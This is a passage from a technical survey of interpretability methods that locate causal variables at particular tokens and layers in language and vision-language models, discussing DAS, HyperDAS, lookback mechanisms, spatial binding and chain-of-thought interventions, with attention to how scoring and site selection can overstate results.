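| Answer token, color questions | 95 (97) | 19 (28) | 94 (100) | 16 (31) |
| Ordering, color questions | 77 (93) | 33 (33) | 77 (91) | 33 (33) |
| Answer token, science questions | 88 (94) | 18 (27) | 88 (99) | 17 (28) |
| Ordering, science questions | 76 (88) | 33 (33) | 74 (84) | 33 (33) |
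| Carry | 31 (35) | 26 (26) | 54 (65) | 26 (26) |
| City's continent | 75 (85) | 61 (62) | 75 (83) | 62 (62) |
| City's country | 57 (67) | 50 (51) | 58 (64) | 51 (51) |
| City's language | 62 (70) | 55 (55) | 63 (70) | 56 (57) |

The DAS scores come from the benchmark paper. Its carry column differs between the conference version and the latest version. The carry scores here are from the latest version, whose results Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code.

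A site that doesn't carry the variable can still get the random score, because an intervention with no effect gives the right answer on some pairs. For the ordering variable, a third of the total score comes from pairs that differ only in the letters of the choices. The answer has the same place in the list in both prompts, so the causal model predicts no change. For the city attributes, the question in half of the pairs is about a different attribute from the one under intervention, so the answer shouldn't change there either. A mean of 57% for the country is therefore only seven points above the random score, while 77% for the ordering variable is 44 points above it.

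The answer token has the highest scores, but they are easy to obtain because the search includes the last token at the last layer. Copying that vector from the source makes the model output the source's letter, which is exactly what the causal model predicts for this variable. Copying whole vectors, with no learned subspace, reaches 99% or 100% at the best site in every model, so a best score near 100% is no evidence that DAS has isolated anything. The ordering variable is a better test because copying whole vectors does not match DAS. On the color questions, it reaches at most 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama, while DAS reaches 93% and 91%.

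The carry has low scores, especially in Gemma. When the prompt has the form "17+25=", the causal mask leaves only the two tested candidates, so an untested position is unlikely to be the reason unless the network spreads the carry over several tokens. The scoring rule may explain part of the result, because the benchmark counts a success only if the network outputs the predicted sum. At layer 19 of Gemma, Muratore and Mathis' own method scored 46.3% under this rule, but 71.3% when they checked only whether the network gave a higher probability to the sum with the carry or the sum without it. The intervention often changed the carry, but the network then output some third number.

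### The best token changes with depth

The summary scores don't show which candidate position scored best in each layer. Muratore and Mathis plotted the scores by depth for multiple-choice questions and found that the best position was the correct letter in early layers and the last token in late ones. They note that the combined curve stays high through most of the network because one position or the other works at each depth.

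A high mean score can therefore come from different tokens in different layers. In an invented example, the correct letter scores 90% in the first half of the layers and 30% in the second half, and the last token does the reverse. Each position alone has a mean of 60%, but taking the better one in each layer gives a mean of 90%. The 90% is accurate for a variable that moves from one token to the other, but it does not support an alignment with the letter alone.

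The correct letter also has the weakness of answer-based rules described earlier, so results at the last token are easier to interpret. Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS for the ordering variable at the last token in layer 17 of Gemma and split the results by type of pair. DAS succeeded on 100% of pairs where only the answer's place differed, 89.5% where only the letters differed, and 85.6% where both differed.

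In 44 pairs from the last group, the source's own letter differs from the letter that the causal model predicts. After the DAS intervention on these pairs, the network gave the predicted letter in 77.3% of cases and the source's letter in 5.3%. When the whole vector was copied instead, the corresponding rates were 45.5% and 13.6%. At this site, then, DAS mostly transferred the answer's place in the list rather than its letter.

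### How choosing the best site can overstate a result

Measured accuracy varies by chance, so the highest-scoring site usually owes its score partly to chance as well as to its position. Suppose the true accuracy is 35% at all 78 sites in the search for a color-question variable in Gemma, and a researcher scores each site on a separate set of 122 pairs, the number available for this model in the benchmark's test. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, and the highest of the 78 scores would average about 45%. In practice all sites share the same pairs and neighbouring layers behave alike, so the sites' errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

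Choosing the best of two or three positions inside a layer raises a score much less than choosing the best of 78 sites. The benchmark's mean score involves only the first choice, so it is less sensitive to luck than the best score. Training also adds some variation. When Muratore and Mathis repeated one run three times, the scores had a spread of ±0.9 points, about as much as a single pair contributes to the score.

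A search over random subspaces measures the combined effect of luck and easy sites, because it has as many chances to benefit from them as the method's own search. For the answer token in Llama, the random search averages 16% on the color questions but reaches 31% in its best layer. A method's best score should be compared with the 31% rather than the average. A learned subspace can also overfit its training pairs, which a random one cannot, so the final score still needs to be measured on held-out pairs.

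*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure to search for the carry. The study uses pairs of four-digit sums that differ in the carry into one column, and whose predicted answers differ only in that column's digit. It trains Boundless DAS on two versions of a model, compares three random starts on a tuning set at the selected layer and location, and fixes the best one before the final test. The site is in layer 7, just before the model works out that column. The interventions produced the exact predicted answer in 3.1% and 9.4% of tuning cases and in 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out cases. Selection did not noticeably inflate these results, and the held-out test makes the failure at this site more convincing.

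Best-site reporting is less of a problem when the aim is to compare positions. For the summaries in their multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues took the highest value across layers at each template position. Every position had the same number of layers, so each had the same number of chances to score high. The ranking of positions is therefore more trustworthy than any single score, although taking the maximum still raises scores more at positions with noisier measurements.

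A hidden test set also helps. BlackboxNLP's 2025 *Shared Task*, a competition on the benchmark, asked entrants to submit their own token indices and feature-extraction code, and the organisers scored both on private data. Entrants could therefore have replaced the hand-picked positions with better ones. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the gains on causal variables came from one team's low-dimensional and non-linear projections, which change the features taken from a vector.

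### Methods that automate other choices

Muratore and Mathis' own method also does not change how positions are chosen. It replaces the executable causal model that normally supplies the predicted answers. The researcher instead lists the possible answers, such as the four letters in a question, and states how an intervention should move the network from one to another. The method reads the network's probabilities for these answers on the source prompt and trains a subspace to reproduce them on the base prompt. With the same amount of training, it scored 90.2% on the ordering variable at the site described above, against 91.7% for DAS. It searches the benchmark's fixed set of candidate positions and keeps the best, so in multiple-choice questions it still needs the correct answer to locate one of the candidates.

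DAS tests one site at a time, whereas *PLOT* (2026) compares the effects of interventions across many sites at once. It matches the effects of changing each variable in the causal model with the effects of intervening at each candidate site, and narrows the location in stages. The matching uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. An advantage over searching for each variable separately is that when two variables both match the same site, the assignment of one affects the assignment of the other. The paper's example of a site is a layer. If token positions were among the candidates, researchers would still have to decide which positions correspond across prompts.

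### How HyperDAS chooses tokens

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork to choose the token positions for each pair of prompts, though the researcher still chooses the layer. A hypernetwork is a network whose output sets up another computation, in this case an interchange intervention on Llama3-8B.

In the paper's illustration, the base is "Vienna is in", the source is "I love Paris", and the variable is the city's country.

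1. **Encode the variable.** The hypernetwork receives a description in words, "The country of a city". It has eight transformer blocks, and in each one it can attend to the description and to Llama's vectors for both prompts, from any layer. Its final vector e represents what to look for.
2. **Score the pairs of tokens.** For base token i and source token j, the hypernetwork combines their two vectors in the chosen layer and compares the result with e. This gives a weight G(i, j). Each base token also has a weight G(i, 0) for leaving it unchanged, and all its weights add up to 1. Ideally "nna", the last token of "Vienna", puts its full weight on "Paris", and the other base tokens put theirs on no change.
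3. **Mix the source vectors.** Each base token gets a replacement vector, the weighted sum of all source vectors and its own old vector.
4. **Choose the subspace.** The method starts from one learned subspace with 128 of the 4,096 dimensions and reflects it in a direction v that it computes from e. The reflection, called a Householder transformation, is I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). It keeps directions at right angles to each other, so the result is a valid DAS subspace, and different descriptions can lead to different subspaces.
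5. **Intervene.** Within that subspace, each base vector takes the value of its replacement.

If P is the projection onto the subspace, steps 3 and 5 together give

new h\_b(i) = h\_b(i) + Σ\_j G(i, j) · P(h\_s(j) − h\_b(i))

Each term is the DAS update for one source token, multiplied by that token's weight. The sum equals the DAS update for "Paris" when that token has all the weight, and zero when the no-change option has all of it.

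The weights make the choice of token differentiable, so gradient descent can train all the parts together while Llama stays frozen. At test time, the method turns the weights into yes-or-no decisions. It keeps a pair of base and source tokens only if the pair's weight is the highest of any pair containing either token, and it leaves all unpaired base tokens unchanged. The method can keep several pairs, and Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS selects more than one token in 53% of cases.

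A location function as defined earlier takes a single prompt, but HyperDAS selects positions using both the base and source prompts. The write position in "Vienna is in" could therefore change if the source were different. A researcher who wants to state the learned alignment as a rule has to check whether this happens.

### A shortcut through the question

Because the hypernetwork has access to so much information, it can succeed without finding the variable. Sun and colleagues found a case of this in RAVEL, a set of tasks about entities and their attributes that is also the source of the benchmark's city questions. RAVEL requires that changing an attribute changes the answer to a question about that attribute and leaves the answers to other questions the same.

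In one example, the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the source is "I love Paris", and the instruction is to find the city's latitude. A correct intervention replaces the features for latitude and keeps those for the country, so Llama still answers "Austria". But the hypernetwork can detect that the prompt is about the country and the instruction is about latitude, and it learned to make no change whenever the two differed. This fully satisfies the second requirement, that other attributes stay the same, without the hypernetwork having to find separate features for latitude and country.

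To block the shortcut, the researchers hid every base token from the mention of the attribute onwards. In the example, the hypernetwork no longer has access to "country" or anything after it. This is enough because Llama's causal mask keeps information about the question out of the earlier vectors. The method requires the city to come before the attribute, as it does here. In "The country in which Vienna lies is", it would hide the city too.

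The mask also narrows the search. HyperDAS cannot select hidden tokens, and they include the last token, which was the best candidate in late layers for multiple-choice questions. This may matter for its choices in different layers. In the source prompt, it selected mostly the entity's tokens at all three depths that the researchers examined. In the base prompt, the choice depended on the layer:

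| Layer | Tokens selected in the base |
|---|---|
| 7 | Unstable, including the start marker and the "is" after the city's name |
| 15 | Mostly the city's name |
| 29 | Often punctuation in prompts formatted as JSON, a data format with braces and quotation marks |

Sun and colleagues describe the punctuation as a previously unknown place where attributes are stored, but the evidence for storage is weak. By layer 29, attention may already have carried the city's attributes to the last token, which the mask makes unavailable, so training can only select a remaining token that has some effect. The scores also peak around layer 15, and a position selected in a layer where the intervention works poorly is only the best of the available options.

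### Why the token weights need a penalty

During training, HyperDAS may use fractional weights that the final test forbids. To prepare it for the test, the researchers added a sparsity loss. Let S\_j be the total weight that source token j receives from all base tokens. With C source tokens, the loss is

L\_sparse = (1/C) · Σ\_j S\_j, counting only tokens with S\_j > 1

If four base tokens each give "Paris" a weight of 0.9, the weights on "Paris" total 3.6, and the loss penalises this total. The penalty strength is zero for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.5.

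Without this loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the entity into most of the base prompt. When the loss was weighted too heavily, the method blended the vectors of many source tokens, probably because the formula penalises copying one source token into many base positions but not mixing many source tokens into one base position. For example, if each of eight base tokens spreads its weight equally over 12 source tokens and the no-change option, each source token receives a total weight of 8/13, and the penalty is zero.

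On the occupation task, the versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive penalty all scored about 94% with fractional weights, though the tokens they selected barely overlapped. When restricted to one-to-one pairs, the version with the excessive penalty failed completely, and the one with no penalty also did badly. Versions that place the variable at very different tokens can therefore all score well with fractional weights, and only the one-to-one test separates them.

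### How much the learned positions help

The table compares HyperDAS with MDAS, a version of DAS that trains on both of RAVEL's requirements and always intervenes on the entity's last token. Each method gets a cause score for changing the attribute it should change and an isolation score for leaving the other attributes unchanged. The table gives the average of the two scores for each type of entity. The symmetric version of HyperDAS, described below, must treat base and source tokens the same way.

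| Entity | MDAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupation | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical object | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verb | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| All five | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

An intervention that never changes anything scores 50, because it fails every cause test and passes every isolation test. The standard version of HyperDAS beats MDAS overall, but most of its lead comes from cities and verbs, and the difference for Nobel laureates is only half a point.

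Much of HyperDAS's improvement over MDAS for cities must come from something other than the learned positions. For city names of three tokens, the symmetric version consistently prefers the last token in both prompts, which is the token MDAS uses, yet it scores 17 points higher over the whole city set. HyperDAS can also adapt its subspace to each example, has far more trainable parameters, and may intervene on additional tokens. Without the hypernetwork's access to Llama's vectors in step 1, the city score fell from 82.4 to 76.1 but remained above that of MDAS. The most useful control would be HyperDAS with its position fixed at the entity's last token and everything else unchanged.

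Selecting the best layer may also have slightly inflated the scores. According to the caption of the results table, they come from the best layer between 10 and 15, while in the text the layer is 15. Both methods had the same choice of layers, so this should affect the difference between them less than their absolute scores.

One epoch of training on the country attribute takes 468,923 teraFLOPs (trillions of calculations) with HyperDAS, 2.4 times the 193,833 that MDAS takes. The extra compute is reasonable if the right token is unknown, because running MDAS at three candidate positions would take more. On top of the 16 GB of memory for Llama, HyperDAS needs 52 GB for any number of attributes, while MDAS needs 4.1 GB per attribute. Training all 23 attributes together therefore takes 68 GB with HyperDAS and about 110 GB with MDAS.

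### Reading from one token and writing to another

If a site holds a variable, it should be possible to both read and change the variable's value there. HyperDAS does not guarantee this, because the hypernetwork can distinguish the source vector from the base vector and so can learn separate rules for reading and writing. In the symmetric version, Sun and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the two vectors during training to prevent this.

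For three-token city names, the standard, asymmetric version reads from the last token of the name in at least 95% of source prompts, but it mostly writes to the second-to-last token of the base. The symmetric version reads from and writes to the last token.

The second-to-last token is arguably a location of the variable. Writing the source's value there changes Llama's answers, so later layers must use information from that token. Attention can carry it to the name's last token or directly to the end of the prompt. Mo and colleagues' result for the second-to-last token of drug names also supports this, and in their experiment the read and write positions had the same role. A network may well keep part of a variable at each token.

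The causal mask gives a strong argument against locating the country at a name's second-to-last token. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Salzburg" into "Sal", "z" and "burg", and "Salzgitter" into "Sal", "z" and "gitter". If the preceding text is the same, the vector at "z" is the same for both names in every layer, because "z" can't attend to later tokens. Salzburg is in Austria and Salzgitter is in Germany, so no function of that vector can give the correct country for both. For such names, an intervention at "z" can at most insert a value that the network never puts there itself. This is useful for controlling the answer, but it doesn't show where the network represents the country.

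The scores also give little reason to prefer the asymmetric pattern. On cities, the symmetric version changed the target attribute more often (a cause score of 76.9 against 70.8), while the asymmetric version was slightly better at leaving other attributes unchanged (an isolation score of 93.9 against 90.9). One would expect this if writing one token early had a weaker effect on all attributes, though the two versions may also differ in their subspaces and in how many tokens they select.

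The symmetric version scores lower overall than the asymmetric one, almost entirely because of verbs, where its cause score drops to 42.3. Without verbs, the asymmetric version averages 81.8 and the symmetric version 80.5. A single symmetric model trained on all five entity types averaged only 54.8 and changed the target attribute in just 2% to 22% of cases. The asymmetric version averaged 80.7 under the same conditions. The symmetric rule therefore gives more interpretable positions for cities but makes training less reliable. It is unclear whether the failures reflect Llama's structure or the difficulty of the optimisation.

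Running the method with the same prompt as base and source would help to decide whether an asymmetric choice is acceptable. An ordinary interchange then changes nothing, but a method that reads at "burg" and writes at "z" still alters the vector at "z". Llama should still give the right country, as well as the right language and continent for the city. If the language or continent changes, the intervention is doing more than setting the country to the value it already had.

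## Variables that move between tokens or spread across them

So far, a location function has taken a prompt and returned a token position. But in the multiple-choice and HyperDAS experiments, the best token changed with the layer, so the location function for a variable X may also need the layer ℓ as input. The function is then L_X(x, ℓ), which returns the position or positions of X in prompt x at layer ℓ.

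### Following one variable through the layers

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced a variable in this way through Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Each image is a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The prompt contains a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

To answer, the model has to work out which panel to read. Suppose the star is in panel 2 of the base image, with the letter T. The source asks about a heart, which is in panel 4 of the source image, with the letter D. Panel 4 of the base image contains a K. If an intervention transfers the choice of panel, the model should answer K. If it transfers the finished answer, the model should answer D, and if it has no effect, T. (These panel numbers are made up.)

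The researchers first replaced the whole vector at the colon after which the model writes its answer. Up to layer 20, the model kept the base's letter in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23 to 29 it gave the letter in the source's panel, and from layer 30 it gave the source's own letter in at least 95% of cases. They then tried every other text token. Only the word for the shape also carried the choice of panel, weakly, in layers 16 to 20. The location function for this variable is therefore

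L_panel(x, ℓ) = the shape word for ℓ = 16 to 20, and the colon for ℓ = 23 to 29

From layer 30 on, the colon holds a different variable, the letter itself. The layer therefore determines both where a variable is and which variable a given token holds.

Sixteen attention heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, move the choice of panel to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues gave these heads the source's information from all earlier tokens, the model answered K in 87.5% of cases. The rate was 47.3% with information from the shape word alone, 9.9% with the question mark after it, and at most 0.2% with any other single token. Some of the information therefore seems to travel through several tokens together.

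These heads also explain the gap at layers 21 and 22. Intervening at either the shape word or the colon in layer 21 misses part of the heads' effect, because some heads have already read the shape word and others have not yet written to the colon.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) looks for such a transfer in sums. At each layer, it overwrites either the last token's vector or all the other tokens' vectors with those from another sum, and checks whether the model outputs that other sum's answer. Comparing the two sets of results across layers shows where the output comes to depend on the last token's vector instead of the others. The method requires prompts of equal length.

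### Pointers and addresses in belief tracking

A variable can also have copies at two tokens in the same layer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using short stories about two characters. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The prompt asks what one of them believes is in a container.

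Their causal model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it comes first or second among things of its kind. The model answers the question with two **lookbacks**. In a lookback, one piece of information has two copies, an **address** at an earlier token and a **pointer** at a later one. The address is stored next to the **payload**, the information that the model may use later. An attention head compares the pointer in its query with the addresses in the keys, and fetches the payload from the token whose address matches.

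For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are:

1. The pointer contains the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, both "second". It matches the address at "coffee", where the payload is that drink's own ordering ID, "second". The last token now holds "second drink".
2. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer in another lookback. It matches the address at "coffee" again, and this time the payload is the word itself.

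To test the second lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a source story with new drinks and the characters and objects in the opposite order, so Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. They copied the last token's vector from the source to the base, layer by layer. After layer 56 the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the copied vector already contained the word. In layers 34 to 52 it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. At those layers the vector means "first drink", which in the base story is beer.

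For the first lookback, the source was the base story with its two sentences swapped. The researchers replaced the vector at each drink in the base with the vector at the same drink in the source. "Beer" is the first drink in the base and the second in the source, so its vector was read from one position and written to another, with a different ordering ID but the same word. In early layers, replacing the vectors did not produce the predicted change, as expected if they mainly encode the word. In layers 33 to 38, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer" because the address at "beer" now matched the pointer from the question.

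| Layers | Token | What the interventions found there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Addresses and the drinks' ordering IDs |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ordering ID of the correct drink |
| From 56 | Last token | The drink itself |

Interventions on whole vectors gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, again with 80 examples per experiment.

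### Why changing one copy can fail

The ordering IDs of the characters and objects are hard to test because both the address and the pointer come from them. Suppose an intervention changes the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup from "second" to "first", and those of Bob and the bottle from "first" to "second". Later layers copy the new IDs to the drinks and to the question, so the pointer still matches the address at "coffee" and the answer stays the same.

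Prakash and colleagues therefore also froze the drinks' vectors at their base values, so that only the pointer changed.

| Intervention | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Pointer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | first | second | second | coffee |
| Change the ordering IDs | second | first | first | coffee |
| Change them and freeze the drinks | first | second | first | beer |

With the drinks frozen, the answer changed as predicted in layers 20 to 34. Without freezing, it mostly did not change. The causal model also predicts no change in that case, so this result is not evidence that the names lack the variable. A test of this site is informative only if it keeps one of the copies fixed.

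*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar precaution with whole spans. It combines the vectors of a span that states the task in one prompt with those of a later span in another. The later span has the same words in both prompts, but its vectors depend on the task before it. The study holds these vectors at their original values in every layer, because the model would otherwise recompute them based on the new task.

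Two copies can also produce a range of layers in which no single site works. In another version of the stories, a sentence states whether one character can see the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a source in which the character can see the actions and used them to try to change the base's answer from "unknown" to a drink.

- Replacing the tokens of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23.
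- Replacing the tokens of the question and answer worked after layer 31.
- Replacing both groups worked from layer 10 onwards, including layers 24 to 31, where neither worked alone.

Their explanation is that in layers 24 to 31 one group holds an address and the other a pointer, so changing only one creates a mismatch. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a gradual transfer without pointers. For example, if some heads read the visibility sentence in layer 24 and others in layer 30, an intervention at layer 27 would also need to change both groups.

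Gandikota and colleagues ran a more direct test on the panels by replacing queries and keys separately. When they replaced the queries of eight heads at the shape word with the source's, the model chose the panel where the base image has the source's shape in 81.0% of cases. When they gave eight heads the source's image keys, the model chose the panel where the source image has the base's shape in 83.1% of cases. Replacing both transferred the source's choice of panel in 95.0% of cases. These results are good evidence that the model matches a request against addresses in the image, because that account predicts a different wrong answer for replacing only the queries than for replacing only the keys.

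Changing many tokens at once also has a drawback, because the intervention may succeed whatever the model has learned. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this for an extreme case in which two prompts of equal length differ only at a set of positions S. The intervention runs the second prompt but, in every layer, replaces the keys and values at S with those from the first.

1. Before the first layer, every position outside S has the same vector in both runs, because it has the same token.
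2. If this is true at the start of a layer, attention at those positions uses the same queries, keys and values as in the first run. The MLP works on each position separately, so the vectors still agree at the end of the layer.
3. By induction they agree in all layers, and the output at the last token is that of the first prompt.

The proof holds even for a transformer with random weights, so a perfect score for such an intervention doesn't show that the tokens in S have any special role. The visibility experiment is less extreme, but its joint intervention still replaces almost every token that could carry information about visibility, so the two failures in layers 24 to 31 are more informative than the success of the joint intervention.

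### Exchanging last tokens between different prompts

When a variable has reached the last token, researchers can transfer it between prompts that have little else in common. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) tested this on 15 retrieval tasks, where each prompt contains a context and a request for one item from it. The tasks include questions about stories, translation and code. One task mixes three prompt templates, so the question can come before the story in the source prompt and after it in the base prompt.

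Suppose the source asks for the city in a story about Alice in London, and the base asks for the character in a story about Bob in Paris. The output depends on the layer at which the last token's vector is copied:

| Layers | Output | What the copied vector contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Bob | Nothing that changes the answer |
| Middle | Paris | The request for a city |
| Late | London | The source's answer |

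The study covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. At the best layer, the model kept more than 70% of its normal probability for the predicted answer in 98 of 106 model-task pairs. In a post about the paper, Alexandre Variengien adds that it kept more than 90% in 56 of the pairs. He explains that the scores are scaled so that answering a random question about the context scores 0.

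In one of his examples, the source ends with "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" and the base with "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:". Given the source's vector, the model continues the base with 3, which followed B, instead of E, which followed C. The transferred request is therefore the specific "find what followed B" rather than the general "repeat what followed last time".

Variengien also warns that the last token may only receive a request that the model assembled at earlier tokens. Gandikota and colleagues later found this for the panels, where the choice appears at the shape word before it reaches the colon. A successful exchange at the last token shows that later layers use the variable from there, but it doesn't show where the model computed it.

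Later studies found similar transfers for other variables. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, gave models example sentences labelled "true" or "false" in one prompt and "cat" or "dog" in another, where "cat" stands for "true". They copied the last token's vector from a source prompt whose answer was "true" into a base prompt whose answer was "dog". If the vector carries the answer separately from its label, the model should output "cat". In Gemma-7B, the share of outputs matching this prediction peaked around layers 18 to 20. The two prompts ended with different test sentences, so the model could not get the predicted answer by solving the base prompt again.

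Prakash and colleagues also copied the last token's vector from one story (the source) into an unrelated one (the base), using BigToM, an existing dataset of questions about beliefs. When the source's correct answer was the first of two options and the base's was the second, the copied vector made the model give the base's first option. This worked in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as in their own stories.

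However, the subspaces that carried the ordering ID differed considerably between the two datasets, so a dynamic alignment with a single projection P may fail on one of them even at the right token and layer.

### Spatial order across strips of an image

Some variables are spread over so many tokens that no single token is enough. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found this for the order of objects in an image. A vision encoder, a separate network, turns the image into a grid of vectors that the language model processes like text tokens. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the grid has 12 × 12 tokens. The test images show three colored squares in a row or column, and each square covers 2 × 2 tokens. The model has to name the color of the square on a given side of another.

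To exchange "left" and "right" without changing any colors, the researchers used a source image with the two outer squares swapped. If the base image has red on the left and blue on the right, the source has blue on the left and red on the right. They copied the red square's tokens from the right of the source to the left of the base, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the source to the right of the base. Each color stays where it was in the base, but its vectors now come from the opposite side of the source. If the model relies on spatial information in these vectors, it should answer "blue" when asked for the square on the left.

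Copying only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Copying whole strips of the image, with the squares and the background around them, changed the answer when the researchers intervened on the encoder's output or on any layer up to layer 24. They tested 100 pairs for each type of image. The result also held for other shapes, photographs of objects and four other models.

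The strips are 4 tokens wide. If they run the full height of the image, the two strips contain 96 of its 144 tokens, compared with 8 for the two squares. Because the strips change sides, the result is an arrangement that occurs in neither image, so this large replacement doesn't simply reproduce the source, which is the usual concern described above. The language model's own position numbers stay with the base's grid, so the information from the encoder outweighed them.

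Copying the squares' tokens alone probably failed to change the answer because the unchanged background still indicated the old order. The squares' tokens do contain spatial information. Linear probes trained on them identified an object's place almost perfectly, and the same probes also detected it in the background. To test the language model's own contribution, Cui and colleagues removed the order from the encoder's output by replacing each square's vectors with those of a lone square in the middle of an image, and the background's with those of an empty image. Copying only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 then changed the answer, because the language model had rebuilt the order in those tokens. So the right location can depend on what other information is available to the network, which neither the prompt nor the layer determines.

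In one experiment, the researchers used no location function and added the probes' directions for spatial order to every image token in natural photographs. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. These figures use the best strength for each image, which raises them for both kinds of direction, but the gains persisted when the researchers chose the strength on separate data. This is causal evidence that the models use the probes' directions, though it can't show which tokens matter.

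### Tokens that the model writes itself

In the experiments so far, a researcher could assign positions before running the model. When a model writes out its reasoning in a **chain of thought**, the tokens don't exist until it generates them, and two runs rarely produce the same text.

The models in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reason in six internal vectors instead of words, so the reasoning positions are the same in every run. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) runs one prompt twice, with a correct and an incorrect result, and copies the newest token's vector between the runs at the same generation step. This alignment is also fixed, but after the two texts diverge, the same step might be a name in one and a comma in the other.

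Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, varied the token position they read from but fixed the one they wrote to. For each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, they used a source prompt to elicit step-by-step reasoning and a base prompt to elicit the answer alone. They copied the vector of one reasoning token into the last token of the base prompt, in the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half of the layers.

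| Share of problems solved (%) | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| With a direct answer | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| With at least one successful intervention | 99.5 | 99.7 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because a problem counts as solved if any of its interventions succeeds. For LLaMA, a chain of 150 tokens gives 2,400 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced the vectors behind successful interventions with random ones of the same length, 20.7% of the interventions still led to the right answer. This suggests that the vector's content usually matters, but random vectors might also solve a large share of the problems if given thousands of attempts.

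The average success rates are more useful. Vectors from verbs succeeded in 41.8% of cases in LLaMA and 47.4% in Qwen, while vectors from numbers entering a calculation succeeded in 13.2% and 11.5%. In both models, vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning also succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% in LLaMA). If the vectors carried partial results, one would expect those from numbers and later tokens to succeed most often.

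A better explanation may be that many of the vectors make the model reason in steps again, despite the instruction to answer directly. Vectors from verbs and names more often led to correct written reasoning, and early ones needed more room to generate text. The interventions are causal evidence that a single vector can change how the model proceeds, but only weak evidence that the vector contains the solution. The comparison between kinds of token gives only correlational evidence about what makes a vector useful, because a token's kind is correlated with its position and the words around it. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), applies the same intervention in three late layers and labels every vector by whether it leads to the right answer, rather than counting only the best attempt.

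Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied the outputs of attention heads instead of whole vectors. They studied 32 simple word problems in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both prompts led the model to write "The answer is", and the write position was the next token. Copying one head's output from one reasoning token did not meaningfully shift the model towards its behaviour with a chain of thought. They then selected the most influential heads for each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and copied their outputs together. This did shift the model's output, while random activations did not. The effect is causal, but the sample is small, and the joint intervention uses heads selected for their effect. Activations from a different problem also had a weaker effect, so at least part of what the heads carry is not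 specific to the problem. This fits the idea that the interventions partly restore a way of answering.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied whole segments of reasoning. They had GPT-5 divide the text into spans and give each one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. GPT-5's label matched the majority of human annotators in 64 of 84 sampled spans. Probes on Qwen3-8B's vectors identified the labels with an AUROC of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the words scored 0.849, and one given only the position scored 0.718. In early layers, information about the label was often concentrated in a few tokens of the span, while in middle and late layers it was spread more evenly.

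These findings come from probes, so they are correlational. In the study's one causal test, blocking attention to the preceding reasoning changes the vectors at the start of the next span. This shows that the vectors depend on the earlier text, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the vectors.

The clearest causal result for generated text comes from Gandikota and colleagues' experiments with panels. When several panels contain the requested shape, the model lists their letters from left to right and has to keep track of its progress. It has to work out this progress again from the text it has already written, rather than update a running record after each letter. What one token computes in a layer reaches later tokens only in higher layers, so a record passed from token to token would soon run out of layers in a 36-layer model.

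To find where the model stores its progress, the researchers copied the vector at the comma after the source's first letter to the colon of a base that had not yet written anything. The base skipped ahead to its next matching panel in 91.0% of cases at layer 20 and 70.0% at layer 21. In a more targeted test, the source's list had reached panel 4, and the base started with its first matching panel after panel 4 in 98.4% of cases at layer 20 and 97.6% at layer 21. The comma therefore holds a place in the image rather than a count of letters. In layers 22 to 28, the same intervention transferred the source's next panel, and from layer 30 it transferred the source's next letter. The location function for the model's progress is "the latest comma, in layers 20 and 21", and it returns a new position each time the model adds to the list.

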